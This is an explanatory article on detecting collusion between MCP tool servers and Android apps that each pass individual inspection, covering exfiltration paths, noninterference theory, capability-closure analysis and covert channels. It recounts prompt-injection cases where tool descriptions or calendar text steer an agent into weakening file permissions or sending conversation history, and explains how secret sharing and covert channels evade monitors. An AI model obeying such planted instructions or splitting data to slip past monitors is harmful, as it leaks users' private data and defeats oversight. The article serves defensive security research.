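# Detecting Collusion Between Tool Servers That Look Harmless One at a Time

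## Tool servers, and what it means for several of them to collude

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a file or sending a message, and other software carries them out. The model itself only produces text, so the agent needs tools to act outside the conversation. In many agents, those tools come from separate programs called tool servers, which a user or an administrator installs one at a time. A developer might connect an agent to servers for a code repository, a database and email, each from a different publisher.

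AI applications usually exchange messages with their tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. In the post announcing the protocol's July revision, its maintainers put downloads of the main development kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported more than 16,000 public servers by August 2025. Community developers had written the vast majority of them, and the sites that list servers vetted them far less strictly than phone app stores vet apps.

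People who check a tool server before installing it usually check it alone. But three servers can each pass such a check and still send private data to a stranger when one agent uses all of them. This is collusion if somebody set up the servers to do this together. The same leak can also come from one dishonest server among honest ones, or happen without anyone intending it, and the agent's behaviour may look identical in each case.

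### Hosts, clients and servers

A host is the application that runs the agent, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. The host contains one client per server, a small component that exchanges messages with that server only. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the part of the specification that defines these roles, allows a server to run on the user's machine or remotely.

The client sends a `tools/list` request to learn what tools a server offers. The server returns a tool description for each one, consisting of a name, a plain-language account of what the tool does, and a schema for its inputs. The host places these descriptions in the model's context, the text from which the model generates its next output. A tool call is model output that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The host sends the call through the right client, and the server runs its own code and returns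 a tool result, usually text. The host adds the result to the context, and the model continues.

A server that searches a user's private notes might list one tool in its description, `search_notes`, with one input, `query`. When the user asks what the surveyor said about the roof, the model outputs a call to `search_notes` with the query "surveyor roof", the server returns the matching note, and the model answers from it. The model chose the tool without the user naming it, which is why Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled". It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

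### Separate servers, one context

Tool servers have no connection to each other, but the model can pass data between them. One of the protocol's design principles is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers; the full history stays with the host. This separation holds for network connections, but every server's descriptions and results end up in the same context, and the model can use anything there to build a new call. For example, if `search_notes` returns a note containing a bank account number, the model may copy that number into its next call, to an email server from another publisher.

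This kind of copying is normal, and the July 2026 revision relies on it more than earlier ones did. The revision removed sessions, which had let a server link one request to the next. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart, now returns an identifier (a "handle"), and the model passes it back as an input to later calls. The maintainers prefer this because "the model can see the handle and thread it between tools," according to the Model Context Protocol release post. A monitor that flagged every call containing text from an earlier tool result would therefore raise false alarms during correct use.

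Instructions pass between servers as easily as data. In *Jumping the line*, the security firm Trail of Bits wrote a tool description falsely claiming that the user's operating system required a certain prefix on every shell command. The prefix makes the user's home directory readable and writable by everyone on the machine. The model applied it when using other tools, without having to call the hostile server's own tool, and the applications the firm tried, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction. The firm described the model as a message relay between servers that the protocol keeps apart. A companion post, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), used a description that tells the model to send the whole conversation to the server when the words "thank you" appear, which the isolation principle rules out. These early demonstrations show that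 instructions can cross between servers this way, but neither measures how often a 2026 model would follow such text.

Servers can also exchange data outside the context. If one server writes to a folder and another reads from it, the data moves over the disk, and neither the model nor the host handles the transfer. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers are also working on a way for data to bypass the model. A draft extension, which the *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) feed carried in November, sends large files directly between the client and a storage service, so the model works with a file's name and size but never reads its contents. The host must first get the user's approval, or apply a policy if no user is present. Someone monitoring only the context would still see that a file was sent, but not what it contained.

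### How the July 2026 specification divides responsibility

The current revision is dated July 28, 2026, and the maintainers plan the next for March 30, 2027. The current one gives nearly all coordination to the host, which creates the clients, controls which connections they may open, enforces security policy and consent, and assembles the context. Each server only has to provide a focused capability and respect the constraints that the host sets. The stated aim is to make servers extremely easy to build.

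The security duties follow the same split, but the servers' duties are stronger. Servers *must* validate their inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. Clients *should* ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, check results before passing them to the model, keep a log, and show the user the inputs of a call before sending it, "to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration". In specifications of this kind, "must" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The requirements therefore cover what each server does itself, while the measures that might catch data passing from one server to another are only recommendations to the host's side. Neither list includes a check on the servers as a group.

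The revision narrows one direct route between servers. Through a feature named sampling, a server can ask the host's model to generate text, and it can include the option `allServers` to request context from every connected server. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists both the option and sampling itself as deprecated, which means they still work for at least a year but new software should not adopt them.

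Some practitioners see the revision as a step backwards. In the opinion piece *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026), an engineer who builds agent systems, argued that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. His example is the handle, which is a string in the conversation, so anyone who can plant or read text there can use it. Under the specification's guidance, servers with authentication should check the caller's authorisation each time they receive a handle. On servers without authentication, the handle works like a password, so Kale's concern still applies. The revision changes less for combinations of servers than his argument might suggest, because the old session linked only one client to one server, and the host was already the only party that could see all the servers.

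User consent has the same gap. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of the previous November set out the principle that users must explicitly consent to and understand all data access. A user can do this for each server separately and still not know where the data can go when all the servers are connected.

### What a per-server scanner inspects

A per-server scanner checks one server for reasons not to install it. It can search the code for dangerous operations and known vulnerabilities, search the tool descriptions for hidden instructions like the one about the shell prefix, and check which permissions the server requests and which network addresses it contacts. Permissions are often in the launch settings that a user copies from a web page. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a launch command that exposes the machine's entire file system to the server. A scanner can spot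 this without reading the server's code.

The output is a verdict on that server. PolicyLayer, a vendor, advertises a catalogue that classifies more than 18,000 tools by their names, descriptions and input schemas. For each server, it offers a record with the publisher's verified identity, the authentication arrangements, a risk grade, a class for every tool and a recommended policy. Mohiuddin's draft *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, which is not an internet standard, describes mcp-safeguard, an open-source tool for detecting types of vulnerability that recur in public reports.

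Scanners have trouble even with single servers. Zhao and colleagues built malicious servers of twelve types, ran existing scanners on servers they had generated, and judged the detection insufficient. A verdict can also become outdated. Some launch settings fetch the newest version of a server at every start, so the user may be running code that no scanner has seen. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) guidance lists agents' ability to call new tools at runtime among the protocol's risks. Better scanners and more frequent scans would help with these problems but not with combinations of servers, because a scanner gives a server the same verdict whatever else the user has installed. Zhao and colleagues also assumed a single malicious server with every other party honest, so their results do not cover servers that work together.

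The protocol's maintainers reached a similar view about annotations, the labels that developers can attach to their tools. An annotation can mark a tool as read-only or as one that reaches outside parties. A dishonest developer can mark a tool read-only when it deletes files, so hosts must distrust annotations from servers they have no reason to trust. Whether a tool that searches email is safe also depends on what other tools the agent has, so even honest annotations are not enough to judge its risk. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers called risk "a property of the session, not of any single server", where "session" means everything the agent has available in one conversation.

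### A notes server, a file server and a backup server

A small invented example makes the problem concrete. Three servers run on one machine, and the agent has no other tools.

| Server | Tool | Reads | Writes to | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | `search_notes(query)` | the user's private notes | nothing | none |
| File | `write_file(name, text)` | nothing | one shared folder | none |
| Backup | `run_backup()` | the shared folder | nothing | uploads to one fixed address |

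A scanner that checks these servers one at a time will find little wrong. The notes server handles private data but cannot send it anywhere. The file server can only write text to one folder. The backup server sends data out, as a backup program should, but only from a dedicated folder, and its tool takes no inputs that could make it send anything else.

Now the user tells the agent: "Get my notes on the house sale together and make sure I don't lose them."

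1. The model, which has all three descriptions in its context, calls `search_notes` with the query "house sale". The result contains the text of a note, bank details included.
2. The model calls `write_file` with the name `house-sale.txt` and the text of the note. The file server saves it in the shared folder.
3. The model calls `run_backup`, with no inputs. The backup server reads the folder and uploads everything in it, and the note has left the machine.

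The note travelled from the notes server to the file server through the model's context, then from the file server to the backup server through the disk. If the host follows the specification's advice and shows the user the inputs of each call, the user sees a note going into a local folder, which looks harmless, and then a backup call with no inputs. The screen never shows the text of the note next to the remote address.

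Without the notes server, the agent can still fill the folder and upload it, but it cannot read the notes. Without the file server, the note reaches the context and stays there, since the notes server cannot write and the backup server accepts no input. Without the backup server, the note ends up in a folder on the user's disk. This assumes that the folder doesn't already hold copies of the notes and that the user does not paste one into the conversation. If a company runs the model remotely, that company also receives the note, with or without a backup server, but the leak meant here is the one to the upload address. That leak requires all three servers, so an inspector who tested them two at a time would pass every pair too. This is an instance of the general fact in security theory that safe parts can form an unsafe whole.

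The file server is hard to catch with a short checklist of capabilities. A popular checklist is the software developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three is open to theft, because a model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or an email. The MCP maintainers use the trifecta to explain why combinations matter, and several current proposals would add labels for its elements. In the example, the notes server has private data, the backup server can send data out, and the file server has none of the three capabilities. An analyst using the checklist would suspect the notes and backup servers together even where no file server exists and nothing can leak, and would miss that the file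 server completes the path. To avoid both errors, the analyst has to follow where data can go, from the source, where sensitive data enters (here the notes), to the sink, where it leaves the user's control (here the upload).

### Coordinated, opportunistic and accidental cases

Nothing so far depends on anyone's intentions. In the coordinated case, one operator publishes all three servers, perhaps under three names, and can read whatever arrives at the upload address. The operator writes tool descriptions that fit together. The notes tool's description includes a suggestion to save long results to a file, the file tool's includes a note that the folder suits material for backup, and the backup tool's includes a recommendation to run it after each new file. Honest developers often write sentences like these. The operator coordinates the servers before anyone installs them, and the servers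 exchange no messages and contain no hidden code.

In the opportunistic case, the notes and file servers are honest, and only the developer of the backup server is trying to get the data. The description of `run_backup` contains an instruction to save any relevant notes to the shared folder first, so that the backup will be complete. A per-server scanner is most likely to succeed in this case, because a backup tool has no obvious reason to give instructions about notes. Willison's weblog describes a more aggressive variant in which a malicious server overrides or intercepts calls meant for a trusted one. The hostile party may not need a server at all. In a demonstration that the Model Context Protocol maintainers recount, the attack began with the text of a Google Calendar event, which reached the model through a calendar server and led it to use a tool that runs code on the user's machine.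 This is also an opportunistic case, because one hostile party makes use of honest components.

In the accidental case, everyone is honest. The upload address belongs to the user's employer, and the user has forgotten or never knew that a few dozen colleagues and a contractor can read what is stored there. The model responds sensibly to the request about the house sale, but in doing so exposes the bank details to people who should not have them.

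The host's log shows the same entries in all of these cases: `search_notes` with "house sale", `write_file` with the text of the note, and `run_backup` with no inputs. Nobody can tell from the calls alone which case it was. The descriptions differ, but a careful operator can make the differences very small.

Detecting a dangerous combination of servers is therefore a different task from proving collusion. Detection depends on what the servers can reach and how data can pass between them, which the host is well placed to find out. To prove collusion, an investigator has to show who controls the servers and what those people wanted. That takes evidence from outside the calls, such as shared publisher accounts, code or infrastructure. Even common control doesn't prove harm, since a company may have ordinary reasons to run ten internal servers for its own staff.

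A user can protect the notes without the proof, because removing the file server stops the leak in every case, as does using a host that asks before letting the text of a private note into the shared folder. A registry that wants to expel a publisher does need the proof. The distinction also affects how to score a detector. Flagging the accidental case is correct for a detector of dangerous combinations but a false alarm for a detector of collusion.

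### Agent skills

Some relevant experiments used agent skills instead of tool servers. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that extends an agent. ClawHub's *MCP Best Practices*, a skill for people who write MCP servers, installs with a single command. OrchestKit's *MCP Patterns*, a skill on the same subject, loads automatically when the conversation matches its topic, so which skills are active together can depend on what the user asks.

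Skills resemble servers in the ways that matter most here. Users install them one at a time, from publishers they may not know, and the text of each skill enters a context that all of them share. Three skills could replace the three servers in the example: one with directions for reading the notes, one with directions for saving text to the folder, and one with a script that uploads it. Removing any one of them would break the path, as removing any one of the servers would.

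Servers and skills are separated from the agent in different ways. A call to a server passes through a client, with a named tool and declared inputs, and the host can log or refuse it there. A skill's scripts typically run in the agent's own working environment with the agent's own permissions. Its text consists of instructions for the model to follow, whereas a tool description is at least nominally documentation. The consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026) contrasts the two by their permissions, describing those of MCP servers as "defined". That is accurate for a well-configured server but overstates the limits on many local ones, as the launch command that exposes a whole file system shows. Experiments on skills are good evidence on whether harmless-looking components can combine into a harmful set, and on whether inspecting them one at a time misses it. They are weaker evidence on how often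 this would happen with servers, because a skill gives an attacker more direct influence over the model and gives the host fewer places to intervene.

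## Theory: why parts that pass inspection can form a harmful whole

A little notation makes the notes, file and backup example exact. Let $S$ be the set of tool servers that one agent can use. A per-server scanner is a function $f$ that takes one server $s$ and returns 1 if it finds a reason to reject the server and 0 otherwise. A risk function $R$ takes a whole set and returns a number, and the user chooses a threshold $t$ above which the risk is unacceptable. Inspecting servers singly fails when

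$$f(s) = 0 \text{ for every } s \text{ in } S, \text{ and yet } R(S) > t.$$

In the example, we can define $R$ as 1 if a private note can reach the upload address and 0 otherwise, and set $t = 1/2$. The three servers are a harmful combination because $R(S) > t$, while $R(T) \le t$ for every smaller subset $T$ of $S$.

A better rule for combining the verdicts would not help. If we replace the file server with a calculator that also passes inspection, the three verdicts are still 0, 0 and 0, but the note can no longer leave. Any rule that uses only the verdicts must treat both sets alike, so it either misses the leak or rejects the harmless set. A scanner could avoid the miss by returning 1 for every server that could take part in some harmful combination, but then it would reject nearly every server that reads private data or writes text.

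A verdict on each server contains too little information to reveal the path. If the scanner instead described what each server reads, writes and sends, an analyst could combine the descriptions to find it. Combining them would be set-level analysis, even though each description came from examining one server.

### Noninterference, and how connection breaks it

Security researchers studied this problem in the 1980s, for computers that hold secret and public data side by side. Their standard was noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had defined. It requires that nothing a public user sees depends on what the secret users do. A system meets this standard if, for every possible sequence of commands, deleting the secret users' commands and running the rest from the same starting state leaves the public output unchanged. The intuition, as stated in UC Davis course slides (2026),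 is that no information then flows in violation of the policy.

*Lecture #16* (Bishop, 2009) describes three small programs named Hughie, Louie and Dewey. Hughie reads a secret bit and has no output. Louie and Dewey have no input and write to a place that anyone can read, Louie only 0s and Dewey only 1s. Each program satisfies noninterference, because Hughie cannot output the bit and the other two have no input to reveal. The example then gives Louie and Dewey one message slot each, from which Hughie can take messages. A slot holds one message, and a program that sends to a full slot has to wait.

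1. Louie and Dewey each put a message in their slot.
2. Each tries to send a second message and has to wait.
3. Hughie reads the secret bit. If it is 0, Hughie takes the message from Louie's slot, and if it is 1, from Dewey's.
4. The program with the emptied slot can now continue, and it writes its digit in the public place. The other one is still waiting.

The public digit equals the secret bit. A monitor that searched every message for the secret would find nothing, because the bit determines only which message Hughie removes. The separate checks relied on Louie and Dewey never having to wait, which is no longer true once they are connected to Hughie. Two tool servers that share a file lock could signal to each other in the same way.

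In real systems, the same commands can give different outputs because of timing or deliberate randomness. Daryl McCullough's generalized noninterference extends noninterference to such systems. If some public behaviour is possible with one sequence of secret inputs, it must be possible with every other sequence too, so a public observer can never rule any of them out. In *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), McCullough examined what happens when such systems are connected. Two systems can each satisfy generalized noninterference while the connected pair violates it.

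The textbook example, which Bishop's slides also use, has two systems called cat and dog. In a slightly simplified version, cat receives secret messages from outside and exchanges a random number of secret messages with a neighbour. At some point it sends the neighbour a public signal to stop counting and publishes one bit, which is 0 if the total number of secret messages it has sent and received is even and 1 if it is odd. Cat is secure on its own because the random number of messages exchanged with the neighbour can make the total even or odd, however many came from outside. Dog also exchanges a random number of secret messages with a neighbour, and it publishes the same kind of bit about its own total when the stop signal arrives. Dog is secure for the same reason.

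Suppose the two systems are connected, so that each is the other's neighbour. Three secret messages come from outside, and five pass between cat and dog. Cat counts eight messages and publishes 0, while dog counts five and publishes 1. The five shared messages appear in both totals and cancel out, so the two bits differ exactly when the number of messages from outside is odd. The public observer therefore learns something about the secret inputs. Randomness hid the count in each system separately, but once they were connected, the same randomness affected both counts.

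McCullough's remedy was a stricter property called restrictiveness. Under generalized noninterference, a system can make up for a different secret input by changing its other secret messages anywhere in the run, including those from before the input arrived. Restrictiveness allows only later changes, and the public behaviour must remain possible even if a public input immediately follows the secret one. Dog fails this test because it has no time to send another message and even out the count if the stop signal comes right after a secret message arrives. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) shows that connecting restrictive systems produces another restrictive system, so checking the parts is enough for this property.

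Guarantees that still hold when components are connected can rule out harmless software. Bishop describes one of them, strong noninterference, as too restrictive because it bans a program that only copies public data into a secret store.

Failures of this kind depend on feedback, where a system's output comes back to it through another system. Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when systems are composed without feedback. In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean found that generalized noninterference is preserved when one system only feeds into the next, but that with feedback, whether it is preserved depends on the particular systems. An agent constantly produces feedback because the result of one tool call shapes the next, which may go to the same server.

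McLean also showed that whether a system has these properties depends on all the runs it could produce, so it can't be determined from a log of one session. Removing some of a secure system's possible behaviours can even make it insecure, because the public output may then be consistent with fewer secrets. An update that only makes a server more predictable could therefore make the system insecure.

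Noninterference is too strict a goal for most agents. A user who asks an agent to email a private note, for example, wants secret data to affect what leaves the machine. The results from the 1980s therefore don't show that any particular set of tool servers is dangerous, but they do mean that someone who has verified each server still needs a separate argument about the connections between servers.

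### Capabilities as rules

A coarser model that ignores timing and chance and describes only what a set of servers makes possible suits tool servers better. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) sets out such a model for AI agents. The paper is a preprint by one author, whose company has filed a provisional patent on the method. Some of the paper's theorems do not hold, but the basic construction is sound and easy to use.

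The model consists of capabilities and rules of the form "if A and B, then C". For the example, three rules are enough:

| Rule | If the agent has | then it can also have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_notes` | the note in the context |
| 2 | the note in the context, and `write_file` | the note in the shared folder |
| 3 | the note in the shared folder, and `run_backup` | the note at the upload address |

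The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the rules can produce from it. The analyst computes it by starting with the set, applying every rule whose conditions are all present, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. With all three servers, the starting set is `search_notes`, `write_file` and `run_backup`. Rule 1 adds the note in the context. Both conditions of rule 2 are then present, so it adds the note in the folder. Rule 3 then adds the note at the upload address, after which no rule can add anything more. The analyst declares in advance which capabilities are forbidden, in this case only the note at the upload address. A set is unsafe if its closure contains a forbidden capability.

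The same calculation for the smaller sets gives:

| Servers | What the rules add | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | note in the context | yes |
| File | nothing | yes |
| Backup | nothing | yes |
| Notes and file | note in the context, note in the folder | yes |
| Notes and backup | note in the context | yes |
| File and backup | nothing | yes |
| All three | note in the context, in the folder and at the upload address | no |

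Spera's central theorem is that the union of two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe. The proof uses three capabilities and one rule, which is that A and B together give a forbidden capability F. A and B are therefore each safe alone but unsafe together. Spera acknowledges that this observation is old in logic and security, but claims that applying it to AI agents is new.

The paper adds that this failure can't arise in an ordinary graph, where each arrow leads from one capability to one other. That is true if the arrows are fixed in advance and each server contributes only starting points, but an analyst can also let each server contribute an arrow. The notes server then adds an arrow from the private notes to the context, the file server adds one from the context to the folder, and the backup server adds one from the folder to the upload address. Each arrow is harmless alone, but together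 they form a path from source to sink, so an ordinary data-flow graph is enough to find this leak. Rules with "and" become necessary when a harm needs two separate things at the same time, such as an encrypted file and its key.

Spera also measured how often ordinary tasks have such joint requirements. Of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several earlier results together. For the larger benchmark, an automatic rule identified these steps, and two people checked a tenth of the sample. The figure covers useful tasks and does not estimate how many real sets of servers are harmful.

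### Which questions are cheap to answer

A computer can find the closure quickly. Spera's algorithm gives each rule a counter of its missing conditions, lowers the counter when one of them appears, and applies the rule when the counter reaches zero. With $n$ capabilities and $m$ rules of at most $k$ conditions each, the work grows in proportion to $n + mk$. For 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules with three conditions each, that is about 16,000 elementary steps.

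Adding a server never removes anything from the closure, so if the full set is safe, every subset is too. One calculation on all the installed servers therefore shows whether any combination of them is unsafe, and the user doesn't have to test pairs and triples separately.

If the set is unsafe, the user will want to know which servers are responsible. The user can find out by removing the servers one at a time, recomputing the closure after each removal, and putting a server back only if the harm has disappeared. The servers that remain form a harmful combination, and finding it takes 30 calculations for 30 servers. There may be a smaller harmful combination, but finding the smallest is NP-hard. This means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the number of servers, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

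A fast general method for finding the smallest harmful set of servers would also solve set cover, a standard NP-hard problem. Suppose a fraud needs ten ingredients, such as a customer list, a signature and a way to send payments. Several servers supply each ingredient, and some supply more than one. The smallest harmful set is then the smallest group of servers that supplies all ten, which is a set cover problem.

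Finding the fewest servers to remove is hard too. If the user of the three servers adds an email server that can send any text in the context, the notes and email servers form a second harmful combination, alongside the notes, file and backup servers. Removing the file server no longer stops every leak. Removing the notes server does, but then the agent can't read notes. To keep the notes server, the user has to remove the email server and either the file or the backup server. With many overlapping combinations, finding the fewest removals is NP-hard, even if every combination is only a pair. If each server is a point and a line connects each harmful pair, the task is to pick the fewest points that touch every line. This is the vertex cover problem.

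NP-hardness matters little to a single user. A user with 30 servers has 4,525 ways to remove one, two or three of them, and a laptop can quickly compute the closure for each.

Two of Spera's other results need correcting because they would mislead someone building a detector. The paper classes the problem of deciding whether a given set is a minimal harmful one as coNP-complete, which would make it intractable in general. But it can be solved by computing the closure of the set and then the closure with each member left out, which takes only n + 1 closure computations for a set of n members. The paper also claims that capabilities bring diminishing returns, and uses this to derive a performance guarantee for methods that pick one capability at a time. Its own three-capability example contradicts the claim. Adding B to an empty set adds one capability, B itself, but adding B when A is already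 present adds two, B and the forbidden F. Combinations are dangerous because returns can increase in this way.

### How many combinations there are

A registry has a harder task than a user, because it doesn't know which servers a customer will install together. It could compute the closure of its whole catalogue, but the answer would be useless. Some server in a large catalogue reads private data and another sends messages, so the whole is almost certainly unsafe. The registry would have to find out which small groups are harmful, and their number grows quickly:

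| Servers | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 |
| 15,465 | about 120 million | about 616 billion |

The larger number is close to the roughly 16,000 public servers that Zhao and colleagues reported. At a thousandth of a second per test, testing all the pairs would take about 33 hours. To catch cases like the notes example, the registry would have to test all the triples, which would take more than 19 years. New versions of servers would make many results obsolete before the search ended.

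A search can skip groups whose members cannot pass data to each other. Blasco, Chen and colleagues (2018) judged it impractical to test all pairs, triplets and larger sets of phone apps directly, so they used rules to narrow the search in this way in *Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming*. Fewer groups of tool servers can be skipped, because the model's context can connect almost any server that returns text with almost any server that accepts it. If a registry recorded which servers people install together, it could skip more groups by testing only those combinations.

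### Secret sharing limits what content inspection can find

Content inspection takes a lot of work, and it also has a limit that no amount of computing can remove. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them, called the threshold, is enough to recover it, but any fewer reveal nothing about it.

With a threshold of two, the method uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is the digit 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that only the remainder after division by 11 counts. If the randomly chosen slope is 5, the line is $y = 7 + 5x$. The two shares are its values at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, which are 12 and 17, or 1 and 6 modulo 11. Someone who has both can subtract them to find the slope, $6 - 1 = 5$, and then subtract the slope from the first share to find the secret, $1 - 5 = -4$, which is 7 modulo 11. Someone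 who has only the first share learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret from 0 to 10 fits that share with exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely. For a threshold of $k$, Shamir used a random curve of degree $k - 1$, which takes $k$ points to determine.

Suppose one tool server reads a password and returns two shares of it, and the agent passes one share to an email server and the other to a calendar server. An inspector who sees only the email traffic or only the calendar traffic can't recover the password, however good the software. Two inspectors who pool their shares can recover it immediately if they know the method. A check on either server alone must therefore return 0 (no alarm) or raise an alarm for reasons unrelated to the password. Searching either share alone for a canary, a planted fake secret, would also fail.

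The limit applies only to the content of the shares. Some component has to read the whole secret to split it, and an inspector who can read that component's code may find the splitting routine. A host can also mark everything a server returns after handling private data, and track the marks instead of the text.

A monitor could also flag data that looks random, even without knowing what it hides, because an email server has little reason to send a block of meaningless characters. This works best when the secret is large and the channel normally carries readable text. However, encrypted backups, compressed files and many of the identifiers that honest servers return look random for legitimate reasons. A share of a 128-bit key fits in 32 characters, no longer than many such identifiers. An attacker can also encode a share in ordinary words, though this takes more text. This kind of monitor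 can detect unusual data, but not what left the machine or whether any of it was private.

### Formal checks of agent protocols

*AgentRFC* (Zheng, 2026) states eleven security principles for agent protocols as invariants, which are statements that must hold in every state a system can reach. Zheng wrote them in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely enough for software to check them. One principle, composition safety, covers properties that hold for each protocol alone but fail when protocols share infrastructure. Zheng built formal models of five ways to combine protocols and found design gaps that analyzing one protocol alone cannot detect.

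In June, *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) reported the results of eleven checks on each of five protocols, including MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent delegate work to another. Of the 55 results, 35 were weaknesses in the specifications, 10 were passes, and 10 were checks that did not apply or fell outside a protocol's scope. No protocol passed every check. Tests on implementations confirmed 12 of the weaknesses, and the other 23 are based only on the specifications. Chaining two MCP connections produced four findings about composition.

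These studies examine the rules for exchanging messages, not a particular set of servers. In the notes example, every message can follow the protocol and the note can still be sent out. A protocol that passed all eleven checks would be a better foundation, but the user would still have to find out where the installed servers can send data.

### The language model has no specification

The noninterference theorems assume an exact description of what each part can do, and the rule model assumes a list of each part's capabilities. An analyst can write such a description for a small tool server, but nobody has one for the language model that passes data between the servers. Whether that model copies a note from one call into the next can depend on the wording around the note and on which model the host uses.

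Mahapatra (2026) measured how large these differences can be in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*. In each trial, an agent received an invented customer record through MCP, and its model could either send a message to a remote agent over A2A or stop. A fixed policy prohibited sending sensitive content without authorisation. The record had a confidential label, no label, or a label marking it as fine to share, but was otherwise identical. Each of four models was given ten records four times in each of these three conditions.

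With the sharing label, Claude Sonnet 5 copied at least one of six record fields word for word in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 5 of 40 without a label. GPT-5.6 Terra copied no fields word for word in its 40 trials with the sharing label, though exact matching would miss a paraphrase. It sent a message in 25 of those trials, so it was not simply refusing to act. The study shows that the same data and policy can lead to opposite outcomes, but it used only ten records and one narrow decision per trial, so it can't give general rates for these models.

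Under rule 2 in the notes example, a note in the context can end up in the shared folder. This may therefore happen anywhere between never and nearly always. An analyst who wants to miss nothing has to assume that the model will copy whatever it can, and will then flag many sets that would rarely leak. Using measured rates would reduce the false alarms, but the rates would need measuring again for every new model. For particular paths, the host can avoid having to estimate how often the model will copy a note by enforcing a limit in ordinary software. If it blocks `write_file` whenever a private note is in the context, rule 2 no longer applies, whatever the model outputs.

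## Evidence from phones: apps that leak data together

Android runs each app in a sandbox, which stops it from reading other apps' files or using protected resources without permission. An app's manifest, a configuration file, lists the permissions it needs, and the user grants or refuses them for that app alone. A contacts manager that can read the address book but has no internet access looks safe on its own, as does a weather app that has internet access but can't read the address book. But Android also lets apps exchange messages, so the contacts manager can send the user's contacts to the weather app, which can upload them.

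Researchers have studied this problem since 2011 and have run their detectors on tens of thousands of real apps. Their results give some idea of how well detectors can find harmful combinations of published apps, and how hard it is to tell which combinations were intentional.

### Soundcomber

Schlegel, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Soundcomber*, built a pair of Android apps that steals credit card numbers from phone calls. Existing defences could refuse to install an app that asked for a dangerous combination of permissions, such as the microphone and the internet. The first app, Soundcomber, therefore asked for the microphone but not the internet, and posed as something like a voice memo app. The theft works as follows:

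1. Soundcomber records the start of each outgoing call and compares the greeting with keywords from the hotlines of known companies.
2. If it finds a match, it follows a stored profile of that hotline's menu. At one bank, callers pressed 2, 2 and 1 before entering their card number, so the next 16 digits were the number. Soundcomber recognises spoken digits and also the key tones, which the microphone picks up faintly.
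3. It passes the digits to a second app, Deliverer, by changing a phone setting such as vibration, which Deliverer can observe. A monitor that reads the messages between apps finds nothing, because there are none.
4. Deliverer, which has internet access but no microphone, sends the digits to the thief.

A minute of recorded speech takes up about 94 kilobytes, but a card number takes only 16 bytes. Soundcomber extracts the number on the phone, so even a very slow channel is fast enough to send it, and the transfer is very hard to detect from the amount of data sent.

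The thief also has to get both apps onto the same phone. Schlegel and colleagues suggested that Soundcomber could advertise Deliverer in a pop-up or present it as a necessary helper. Soundcomber could also work without Deliverer by using the phone's browser to open a web address that contains the card number. That would be an opportunistic case, since the browser isn't malicious. However, the user might notice the browser window.

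### Channels between apps

*Analysis of the Communication between Colluding Applications on Modern Smartphones* (Marforio, Ritzdorf and colleagues, 2012) measured how fast a source app with private data could pass it to a sink app with internet access. It also tested whether two research tools would catch the transfer. TaintDroid marked private data, a technique called taint tracking, and warned the user when marked data left the phone. XManDroid enforced rules about which apps could communicate. The table lists some of the channels between the apps and their speeds on a Nexus One phone.

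| Channel | What the source app does | Bits per second | TaintDroid | XManDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal storage | writes a file that other apps can read | about 292,000 | caught | caught |
| Shared preferences | writes to a settings file that other apps can read | about 76,000 | missed | caught |
| System log | writes a line in the phone's log | about 2,900 | missed | missed |
| Type of message | encodes the data in the choice of message type | about 3,400 | missed | caught |
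| Free disk space | fills and empties part of the disk | 13 | missed | missed |
| Processor frequency | makes the processor work hard or rest | 5 | missed | missed |

Even the slowest channel on this phone could pass a GPS position in about 20 seconds and a few contacts in about five minutes. TaintDroid lost its marks on data that passed through parts of Android written in another programming language, and it could not follow data that an app encoded in its own behaviour. XManDroid did better because it blocked the communication without examining the data, so it could also stop two legitimate apps from sharing harmless data.

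Marforio and colleagues attributed the problem to a permission system based on the assumption that a phone can safely run apps together if it restricts each one independently. They added that asking users to approve each app separately leads users to believe this too.

### What counts as collusion

Researchers disagreed about whether colluding apps must have a common author. An early technical report by Marforio, Francillon and Capkun, *Application Collusion Attack on the Permission-Based Security Model*, described collusion by its effect, which is that apps communicate and so carry out operations that their declared permissions should rule out. In *On the Need of Precise Inter-App ICC Classification* (2015), Elish, Yao and Ryder counted apps as colluding only if the same malware writer had written them. A survey by Bhandari, Ben Jaballah and colleagues, *Android Inter-App Communication Threats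 and Detection Techniques* (2016), treated a common developer as possible but not necessary.

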